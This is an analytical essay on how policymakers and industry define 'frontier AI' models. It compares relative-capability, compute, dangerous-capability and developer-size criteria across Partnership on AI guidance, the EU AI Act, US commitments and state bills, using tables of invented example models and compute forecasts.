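# Defining frontier AI models by how far they advance the state of the art across text, image, audio, video and action

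## What the category says and what depends on it

"Frontier AI" is a common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, researchers and developers use it for models that need more testing, more disclosure or a slower release than the rest, but they disagree on what it covers. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) groups definitions by whether they are based on capability relative to other models, capability together with risk, or the amount of computing used in training. It also says critics consider the term hype that draws attention away from actual harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the term for AI that "matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced AI".

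The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions, set a higher threshold. In October 2023, shortly before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, it published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a voluntary framework for organisations that train AI models. Its most extensive practices are for models that go significantly beyond the state of the art, so a model that only equals the best existing one doesn't qualify. This wording leaves much open, which makes the category hard to apply to a real model.

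### Basic terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A modality is a kind of input or output: text, images, audio, video, or action, which includes mouse clicks, computer commands and robot movements. A multimodal model handles more than one modality.

Generality and frontier status are different properties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines generality as the range of tasks a model performs and frontier status as its capability relative to its contemporaries. A small, cheap chatbot can therefore be general-purpose even if it is years behind the best models.

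The state of the art is the best performance so far by any model in a stated reference set, the group of models used for comparison. The evidence usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures an input to training rather than the model's capability. A relative definition classifies a model by comparing it with other models, so its cutoff moves as they improve. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, risk or compute.

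### The three model types

Partnership on AI sorts foundation models into three types. "Specialized Narrow Purpose" models, such as those that generate music, do one well-defined task and have limited potential for harm. The middle type, "Advanced Narrow and General Purpose", is very broad. It includes text-to-speech, voice impersonation, image and video generators, coding assistants, scientific models, chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and multimodal models such as GPT-4.

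The top type is "Paradigm-shifting or Frontier". It is for general-purpose models at the cutting edge, those that "significantly advance capabilities across modalities compared to the current state of the art". To help a provider decide, the Partnership adds four "key considerations" and asks whether any of them applies, even if the model does not meet them all:

- The model makes possible significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art.
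- Its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or its computing resources greatly exceed current standards, in a way that demonstrates a breakthrough in scalable training.
- It shows evidence of self-learning beyond that of current AI.
- Its provider lets it execute commands or act directly in the real world, through released interfaces or applications.

Only the consideration about advanced capabilities restates the description. The one about parameters and compute concerns inputs, and it fits poorly with the Partnership's claim that its guidance avoids "solely equating model size or generality with risk", since on a literal reading scale alone could put a model in the category. The text does not define "self-learning", which might mean that a model keeps learning after release, improves by training on its own output, or helps build its successor, and these are very different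 achievements.

The action test is also odd because its result depends on what the provider has connected to the model. The same model fails as a plain chatbot and passes once the provider adds a tool for sending email. A tool that any developer can attach is hardly an advance on the state of the art, though there is a case for counting it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a capability definition in which the boundary of the frontier shifts with tools, permissions and operating environments as well as with technical progress.

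It is also unclear how many considerations a model must meet. The website uses the word "any". In the checklists that Partnership on AI issued in November 2024, a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some of these criteria", which may mean one or several. The checklists kept the same description of the type. In a blog post from the same month, *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, Partnership on AI shortened it to paradigm-shifting general-purpose models that "advance the current state of the art". The blog post is not the guidance, but it omits "significantly" and "across modalities", the two phrases that make the category hard to apply.

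### What the choice triggers

A provider picks a model type and then a type of release, and the combination determines the list of practices. The four types of release are open access, in which anyone can obtain the model's weights (its parameters); restricted access through a hosted service; closed development inside the organisation; and research release. Each practice is either "baseline", the suggested minimum, or "recommended", which goes further.

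Under restricted access, the usual route for commercial models, 11 guidelines apply to a specialised model, 19 to an advanced one and all 22 to a frontier one. Advanced and frontier models differ by more than those three guidelines, because several practices that are recommended for advanced models are baseline for frontier models.

| Practice under restricted access | Advanced type | Frontier type |
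|---|---|---|
| Disclose plans for testing and risk management before research begins (a "pre-systems card") | Not on the list | Baseline |
| Develop at small scale first, then deploy in limited trials before full release | Not on the list | Baseline |
| Give outside evaluators enough access, computing resources and time | Controlled access only | Baseline |
| Choose outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) for their independence | Recommended | Baseline |
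| Provide enough transparency for third parties to inspect models and data | Recommended | Baseline |
| Assess severe risks to the labour market and share the findings | Not on the list | Baseline |

In general, a provider whose model moves up a type has to do more work, and do it earlier. Transparency for third-party inspection is an exception, since it is baseline for specialised models too and drops to recommended only in the middle of the scale.

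The pre-systems card is due before research begins, when there is no model to test. A provider who waits for benchmark results before deciding the model's type will miss the deadline. The Partnership asks frontier developers to forecast a model's capabilities before development starts, so in practice the classification has to begin as a prediction, which later tests may overturn.

The choice between advanced and frontier matters most for open release. An advanced model has 19 guidelines for releasing it openly. A frontier model has no such list, and there is only advice to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and the prospect that open release "may become viable" once adequate safeguards exist. A frontier model that stays inside the organisation has far fewer guidelines. Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist has eight for that case, including red teaming, which is not among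 the five on the website for an advanced model under closed development.

### When an update reopens the question

The Partnership has a separate rule for models that change a great deal after release. A "Significantly Enhanced Update" is one that greatly extends a model's architecture, knowledge, modalities or capabilities, poses new risks that need evaluation, or meaningfully widens its possible uses, good and bad. Any one of these may again be enough. Examples given by the Partnership are a text-only model extended to text and video, and a model that gains a connection to live databases. After such an update, the Partnership encourages the provider to go back through the guidelines for its model and release type.

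The update rule compares a model with its own earlier version. A text-only model that gains video would call for renewed governance even if a dozen rivals already handled video well and the state of the art had not moved. This makes the rule much easier to apply than the frontier category, because the provider needs to know only its own product. The rule covers when a provider should look at a model again, but not whether the updated model now belongs in the top type.

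### What the wording leaves open

GPT-4 was among the strongest models on the market in October 2023, and the Partnership put it in the middle type. This is the best evidence that the top type was meant for models beyond the leading ones of the day. The only example given for the top type is "Extremely large multimodal models", with no product named, and the later checklists for that type name none either, so providers have GPT-4 as a clear case below the line but no example product above it.

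The action test strongly supports the opposite conclusion. AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal with little human oversight, were still a novelty in 2023 but are now ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents that the public can access, nearly all of which run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. All 30 can write to a computer, but this was a condition of inclusion, so it shows nothing about agents in general. Who makes the agents matters more, because the Partnership's test concerns actions that the model's own provider makes possible. The index includes ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, whose makers also produce two of the chatbots that the Partnership lists as examples of the middle type.

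*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they let an agent read data, help it analyse data, or let it change something outside itself, for instance by editing a file or making a payment. The last group, called action tools, rose from 27% of total tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures are approximate because Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether agents actually called the tools, but the increase is clear. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files.

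Read literally, the action test would put today's leading chatbots and many modest office assistants in the top type. The rule for doubtful cases could push more models there, since a provider whose model does not fit one type should choose the type of higher capability. Read by its description alone, the top type might be empty for long periods, until a model made a large enough advance. The softer wording in the 2024 checklists, "could be considered", allows judgement between these readings but gives no method for making it. The same checklists also made the action test more explicit by adding the words "agentic AI", just as agents were becoming common.

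Partnership on AI's later work on agents draws finer distinctions. Its September 2025 report on detecting agent failures ties the risk to the stakes of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Madhulika Srikumar, who led the work on the 2023 guidance, makes a similar argument in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), which calls for monitoring an agent that runs compliance checks on a loan application more heavily than one that summarises meeting notes. Graded in this way, the ability to act is a fair guide to how much care a deployment needs, but a poor sign that a model has advanced the state of the art.

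### The choices a definition must make

Other definitions are more specific. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance on a wide range of general capability benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. They also quote the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which requires a general-purpose model to outperform all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

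Take a new model that exactly equals a rival from last month and beats everything older. It is frontier for Brundage and colleagues and for the Forum. By the Partnership's description it is not, because it advances nothing. The definitions differ because their authors made different choices, and anyone who wants to define a frontier by capability advance has six of them to make:

- The reference set. "Current state of the art" could refer to every publicly released model, only to those in wide use, or also to models that developers keep to themselves. The Forum's 12-month rule is one answer. The Partnership gives none.
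- The measure. Brundage and colleagues use general benchmarks, and the Forum allows tests of dangerous capabilities as an alternative. Some laws use training compute instead. The Partnership mentions capabilities, scale, self-learning and action, and attaches no test to any of them.
- The margin, meaning the amount by which a model must beat the reference set. For the Forum any lead over the older models will do, and Brundage and colleagues allow a model to trail by a year. "Significantly" asks for more than either but supplies no number.
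- Breadth across modalities, which could mean an advance in all of them, in most, or in more than one.
- The time of assessment. Before training there are only forecasts. After release the model itself becomes part of the state of the art, and the Partnership has no rule on whether it then leaves the category. If "current" meant October 2023, every leading model of 2026 would qualify.
- The assessor. On the Partnership's website the provider selects its own type from a menu, and no outside body confirms the choice. Staff of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sat on the working group that helped to write the guidance, so some of the companies with most at stake in the classification had a hand in its terms and would also be the ones to apply them.

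## The case for defining the frontier by relative capability

Governments and developers single out frontier models because of what those models can do. On this view, they should compare each model's abilities with those of its rivals and pay less attention to its size or training cost. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach, as do the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul summit in 2024. However, their rules differ enough that the same model can qualify under some and not others.

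### Proxies and unfamiliar models

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose. One way this happens is through distillation, in which a developer derives a small model from a large one and keeps much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), concludes that models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

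Fixed technical limits also go out of date. In the 1990s and early 2000s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. Commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". A rule that compared each computer with the fastest ones on sale would have stayed current without an amendment.

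The better reason to care about a model's rank is novelty. When a new model can do only what older ones could, testers know roughly how such models fail, and the police and the press have seen how people misuse them. A model that goes beyond all earlier ones has no such record. The European Commission's official Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gives this as a reason for the EU's extra rules, saying that the most advanced models may pose novel risks because "they are pushing the state of the art". *Recital 111* of the Act adds that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

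*Legal Considerations* goes further and discusses an "epistemic element", a part of the definition that would separate well-understood models from poorly understood ones. US chemicals law already works like this. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that companies make or have made in the country. Any substance not on the list counts as new, and manufacturing it requires a licence.

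A regulator can look up a chemical on a list, but no such list exists for AI models. To decide whether a model is well understood, the regulator would need either a formal process or some proxy for unknown capabilities, as the paper acknowledges. Relative capability is a fairly good proxy, because a score above every earlier model's is the most visible sign that nobody has dealt with such a model before. It can still miss a model with an ordinary score and an unusual design. Capability is also much harder to measure than compute, and developers generally cannot measure it until they have trained the model. A relative definition is therefore a more relevant test than a compute threshold, but a less certain one.

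### Exceeding the state of the art

The narrowest rule covers a model only if it beats everything released before it. Partnership on AI's top model type follows this rule but requires the model to be "significantly" better. The commitments that several companies made at the White House in July 2023 also follow it. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models, such as internal and external red teaming, apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document defines these as models more powerful than any released model, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, "in the case of image ...", DALL-E 2.

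The mention of DALL-E 2 gives image generators a reference point. A new image generator had to beat another image generator to fall within scope, so nobody had to decide whether it was more powerful than a chatbot. The text includes no such reference point for audio or video. It also includes no test for "overall more powerful", and it is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day a company releases its next model.

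The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published two months later in September, drops the named products, including DALL-E 2, and applies to models that are more powerful overall than the company's own "current most advanced model". This version is easier to apply, because a company knows its own best model and can test it directly. It also covers companies that trail their rivals, since they must still red-team each new model that beats their own previous best, but it no longer identifies the frontier of the whole field.

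### Matching the best models

The EU's rule also covers models that only equal the state of the art. Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Because "models" is plural, the most advanced could be a group of five, and a new model may need to match only the weakest of them. A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities counts as having "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute passes a set level. Researchers have also proposed ways to identify them from benchmark scores, for instance in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

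A provider can contest the classification. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model is unfinished. The burden of proof is on the provider. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks that the provider has to manage. The obligations continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments,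 and end if it accepts them.

This right to rebut makes the EU's test relative in substance. Training compute determines which models are presumed to be covered, but a comparison with other models can overturn that presumption, so a company that spends heavily on training and gets a mediocre model may avoid the classification. Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

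The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 accepted nearly the same wording. The first 16 included Amazon, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as held in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". "Present" is a little broader than the EU's "recorded", since a model can have abilities that nobody has yet measured.

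The Seoul text uses relative capability only to decide which models are in scope. For those models, each company promises, regardless of its rank in the field, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below them.

### Staying within a year of the best

Some definitions count a model as frontier even if it is behind the best current models. The Frontier Model Forum requires a model to beat only those "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum uses this definition to decide who can join, and made it broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work. That is a reasonable aim for an industry body, but it has little to do with how much risk a model poses.

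Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check the safety claims of every company within their one-year allowance. Their scheme has four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on the company's own information to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level for frontier developers in general, and want the companies at the very front to reach the next level soon. With graded duties, the definition can be somewhat less precise, because a small error in a model's rank affects how closely auditors look but not whether they look at all.

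### Matching a frozen reference

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, compared new models with those of 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, as measured by benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models. The drafters wanted the law to keep working as training became more efficient, so that a model as capable as a 2024 model of that scale would be covered even if its developer had used far less compute.

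The phrase "in 2024" fixes the standard, so the rule works much like an absolute threshold even though it is written as a comparison between models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, which analyzes an earlier version, describes the test as similar expected performance on commonly used benchmarks and mentions no year. Without a year, the standard could rise over time, because the same 10^26 FLOP produces a better model as methods improve.

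The clause would have been awkward to apply at first, because a developer in 2024 would have had to estimate the scores of a model that was not yet on the market. When the bill was under debate, the most capable models had used at most 5×10^25 FLOP, according to *Legal Considerations*, and Maldonado dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3, to February 2025. One practical advantage was that a developer could apply the clause before training began, because it depended on computing power and expected performance.

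MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics also feared the clause would over time catch smaller models with similar general ability, even ones that did worse on any given benchmark. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replaced the clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that the performance clause had brought in capable models that used little compute, while the cost requirement excluded models that used a lot of compute but were cheap to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

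### Keeping the definition current

Maldonado's article asks Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop "a dynamic definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks" that frontier laws address. The Center would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. Maldonado cites Article 3(64) as a precedent. She wants the category to stay small, and warns that a fixed compute threshold meant for a handful of models is on course to cover a couple of hundred.

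The proposal calls for a definition but does not provide one. It does not specify whether a model must beat the best existing model, match it or come within some distance of it. "Capabilities relevant to the risks" could also mean skill at particular dangerous tasks, which is a different measure from general rank.

Rulemaking can also be slow. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. The Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision also made it easier to challenge an agency's definition of a term when Congress has not clearly told the agency to write one. An explicit instruction of the kind Maldonado wants would largely deal with the legal risk but would not remove the delay, although Congress could shorten the procedure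 by statute.

The EU writes the comparison into the law, so the meaning of "most advanced models" changes on the day a better model appears, without an amendment. The drawback is that nobody publishes the current threshold. A provider near it has to work it out from other companies' results and then persuade the Commission that its answer is right.

### The rules applied to five invented models

The table below follows five imaginary models from five developers. It assumes that a single score can sum up a model's general ability, which is disputed. Before model A, the best score was 55, held by a model already in wide use for more than a year. Each new model is widely deployed at release, and no further model appears in the year after E. The frozen reference is a score of 70. The match rule uses the single best model as its standard, and the lag rule uses the Frontier Model Forum's wording.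 Each cell gives the result at release and then a year later, when the test compares the model with every other model then available.

| Model | Release | Score | Exceed the best | Match the best | Within a 12-month lag | Match a frozen 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | 60 | In, then out | In, then out | In, then in | Out, then out |
| B | June, year 1 | 75 | In, then out | In, then out | In, then in | In, then in |
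| C | August, year 1 | 75 | Out, then out | In, then out | In, then out | In, then in |
| D | October, year 1 | 68 | Out, then out | Out, then out | In, then out | Out, then out |
| E | March, year 2 | 90 | In, then in | In, then in | In, then in | In, then in |

At release, the exceed rule covers three models, the match rule covers four, and the lag rule covers all five. The frozen reference also covers three, but it leaves out A, which was the best model in the world when it came out, and includes C, which did not advance the state of the art.

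A year later, the exceed and match rules keep only E, and only because no model has overtaken it. The lag rule keeps A, B and E. Under the Forum's rule, a model that sets a record cannot be removed for at least a year, because a later model counts against it only after 12 months in wide use. The frozen reference never removes a model, and it would also admit a cheap model that scored 71 in year 6, however many better models existed by then.

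Small differences in wording change some of these results. Under the rule that Brundage and colleagues use, C would still count as a frontier model after a year, because its score of 75 equals the best score from 12 months earlier. The Forum's definition excludes C because it does not outperform B. By that August, the definition also excludes B, because B does not outperform C, which has now been in use for a year. Without E, there would then be no frontier models under the Forum's definition. Exact ties across a range of benchmarks are rare, so this is more a drafting flaw than a practical problem. Under the White House's September 2023 wording, all five would have counted as frontier models at release, provided each beat its own developer's previous best.

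### Overtaken models that are still dangerous

Model B drops out of the exceed category after two months, when C equals its score, and out of the match category when E appears the following March. B itself hasn't changed, so if it could help someone attack a power grid in June, it still can in March, and it may have far more users by then. The faster the field moves, the sooner each model would leave these categories and the less time it would spend under the strictest rules.

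One reply is that society adapts, and the Commission's questions and answers list "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" among the reasons the set of systemic-risk models may change. This is plausible for some dangers. Once people know that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies can use the same model to find and fix it. It is much less plausible where a defence takes years to build, as with a new vaccine. Neither rule depends on whether anyone has adapted. B leaves each category because another model arrived, whether or not regulators have learned anything about B. The chemicals list that inspired the epistemic approach does better here, since a substance counts as new until it is on the list, whatever else comes to market.

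A provider's duties can also continue to have effect after a rival overtakes its model. If a company must test and secure a model before release, that work is already done when the rival pulls ahead. The Commission goes further in its guidelines and expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. It is also unclear whether an overtaken model leaves the EU category. A provider submits any arguments against classification with its notification, and Article 52 gives a later right to reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission has designated. The article sets out no way to leave for a model that qualified on its own capabilities and then fell behind. The questions and answers nevertheless describe the category as one whose members change, so this needs to be clarified.

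A third reply is to add another test for models that fall below the moving frontier. The Commission accepts that some of these models may pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or because of scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model to extend what it can do. That is why it has the power to designate them. Seoul's risk thresholds serve a similar purpose. These additions work, but they mean that relative capability is no longer the sole test. The objection therefore succeeds against a scheme that relies on rank alone for a model's whole life. It does little to weaken the case for using rank to decide which models need extra scrutiny before their first release, when they are least familiar.

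### Close followers

Model C has the same score as Model B but none of its duties under the exceed rule, because C came out two months later. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on security policy, raised this problem within days of the July 2023 commitments. It thought models beyond the frontier were an important category to regulate, but pointed out that the commitments left out any new system only as capable as GPT-4. They also appeared to leave out systems narrower than GPT-4.

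Supporters of the exceed rule can answer that C is less of an unknown than B was, because testers have already seen what a model with a score of 75 can do. This would be a good answer if C had come two years after B, but after two months there is little experience to draw on, and most of it concerns B. C comes from another developer, with different training data and perhaps weaker security or fewer safeguards. Two models with equal scores can also be good at quite different things.

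The order of release is a poor basis for the distinction. The developers of B and C were probably training their models at the same time, and neither could know who would finish first. A company that expected to launch a record-breaking model would have to plan for the strictest testing, then find the duty gone if a rival launched the week before. It might even gain by waiting, since the second company could release an equally powerful model with much less work.

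Changing "exceed" to "match" would bring in C but still exclude a model that scored 74, so a developer could avoid coverage by a single point. The plural in Article 3(64) may solve this problem for the EU, if the Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a group with some spread in capability. The White House's September 2023 wording also solves it, since a follower nearly always beats its own developer's previous model. The lag rule is the most thorough solution and covers every serious follower for about a year. However, it also covers D, which was seven points behind the best model at release, so a covered model no longer has to advance the state of the art.

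How much a follower gains by staying outside the frontier category depends on the rules for models outside it. The July 2023 promises to red-team a model and publish a report on it did not apply to a follower's model. Partnership on AI's scheme would place that model in the middle type, which still carries most of the top type's guidelines when access is restricted. A narrow top category is much easier to defend when the category below it has demanding rules.

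## The case for training compute, dangerous capability or developer size instead

Ranking a model requires measuring it against its rivals, usually after the developer has already paid to train it. Most lawmakers who have defined a frontier category have avoided this by using other criteria. The most common is training compute, and the others are the model's ability to cause a particular kind of serious harm and the size of the company that develops it. None of the three shows whether a model advances the state of the art, but their supporters think regulators don't need to know that.

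### Training compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. For most language models, the estimate is about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13), or 3.6×10^25, operations (FLOP). An outsider can check such a figure from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1×10^25 operations. A false figure would be hard to hide because a cloud company that rents out the chips also knows most of those numbers.

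Unlike a capability benchmark, a compute rule could classify models before research begins, which is when Partnership on AI's first duty for frontier developers falls due. A compute rule also lets a university or start-up that could never afford a training run large enough to qualify know, without legal advice, that it is outside the category.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Three US states use a threshold of 10^26. California's SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, so the law applies before the model is finished. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same number. All three laws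 have been enacted and cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Two texts before Congress also set the threshold at 10^26. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a discussion draft from June 2026, whose threshold De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) is a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two House committees as considering it. The bill counts compute from the original training run and from any later "substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Regulators could also adjust the threshold without a new statute, as Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER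 Act Explained*.

### A fixed line in a growing field

The main weakness of these thresholds is that they stay fixed while training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its 90% interval.

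The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last counts only that year's releases.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
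| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act at the end of 2023, its threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier. Only four models had passed it, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used 5×10^25. The median forecast is that three models will exceed 10^28 by the end of 2028. A model just over the EU's threshold would then have used less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest, and people would not ordinarily call it one of the most advanced. The American threshold of 10^26 mostly delays this problem, since about as many models are forecast to exceed it by the end of 2028 as to exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026.

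These are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover, because some models will be available only in China, for instance, and Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose under the EU's Act. Their database also leaves out obscure models, which pushes the estimates down. Even the low end of the range has over a hundred models exceeding the EU's threshold.

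Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could respond either by hiring more staff and lightening the duties on less risky models, or by taking some models out of scope. A regulator that can raise the threshold can remove models fairly easily, but it has to keep raising it, and each time it must decide how much compute is now too common to justify regulation.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run adjusts automatically and is based on an input that developers can plan for. Under one version, a regulator would identify the existing model trained with the most compute every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that amount. If the largest had used 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next three months would be 5×10^25. Developers would know the threshold in advance, and the number of models covered would stay at about 15 a year.

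If the compute threshold is tied to the largest training run, the regulator needs an honest figure for that run, and one very large run that produced a mediocre model would raise the threshold and release other companies from their duties. The threshold also covers every model near the front, whereas Partnership on AI asks whether a model's resources "greatly exceed" current standards. To match that wording, the threshold would have to be above the largest run, say at ten times its compute. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute of frontier models, so a tenfold jump would equal about a year and a half of normal growth, and a company could avoid the category indefinitely by growing at the usual pace.

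### Efficiency, distillation and reasoning

Training compute measures how much computation went into a model but not how well the developer used it. Researchers keep finding better designs, data and training methods, so the same result takes less compute each year. If the compute needed fell to a third every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years and 3.7×10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold would therefore cover a growing number of ordinary models as spending rose, while better methods would let a growing number of capable models fall below it.

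Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, widens the gap between training compute and capability. If the large model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 5×10^24, only the large one exceeds the compute threshold, though the small one may nearly match it on the kinds of task the answers covered. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed this by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. But to enforce such a rule, a regulator has to know where the training data came from, and hardware records don't show that.

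Reasoning models raise a separate difficulty, because training compute doesn't fully determine how well they perform. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, and generally do better on hard problems when they can use more steps. The compute for those steps is used when the model answers, so it doesn't count toward the training total. The same model can therefore perform at different levels depending on how much its user is willing to spend, while its official compute figure stays the same.

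Some of this skill comes from extra training after the main run, which does count toward the compute total. But De Mooy points out that such training can change a model's abilities while using little compute. The FRONTIER Act's rule of adding up later modifications would catch only those that use a lot of compute. A model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP that improved greatly after another 10^24 would still be well under the threshold. De Mooy adds that developers can arrange their compute to stay below a threshold.

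Her description of compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk" seems right. A screen can reasonably include too many models if a closer look follows, as it does in the EU, where the provider can contest the presumption. Missing a model is a more serious error, because that model may never get the closer look. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* avoids the problem by setting no fixed threshold for compute or parameters, but this leaves developers without a number to plan around.

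Training compute works least well as a criterion when a definition has to cover several modalities. It is a single total for everything a model learned from text, images, sound and video, so it doesn't show which ability improved. The best video generator of its day may also use less compute than the best chatbot, so a threshold that suits language models may miss an important advance in video.

### Dangerous capability

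Compute and general capability are both proxies for risk, so regulators could instead define frontier models by the danger they pose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), which shaped much of the later debate, ties the definition to the potential for dangerous capabilities "sufficient to cause severe harm", so that any regulation would clearly serve public safety.

Defining frontier models by dangerous capability avoids both main objections to defining them by relative capability. A dangerous model stays in the category after a rival overtakes it, and a close follower with the same ability is also covered. A model that set records in transcribing speech or composing music, but was no more dangerous than its predecessors, would face no extra duties.

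A category defined by dangerous capability would still grow over time, as cheaper models reached levels of skill that were once rare. This growth is a fault in a compute threshold because many of the added models are harmless, whereas each model added under a capability definition can do the harm in question, unless society has found a defence in the meantime. But if millions of people could build such models, rules aimed at developers might stop working. Anderljung and colleagues accept this, and suggest that regulators might then focus more on controlling how people use the models and protecting against dangerous uses.

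The main weakness of defining frontier models by dangerous capability is that somebody has to think of the danger first and build a test for it. The first model to show an unexpected harmful ability would pass every existing test. Relative capability works best in this case, because a record score is itself a warning. Tests of dangerous skills also come as late as other capability tests. A good test can be dangerous to publish, so the US government has kept its test secret.

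### The NSA's classified line

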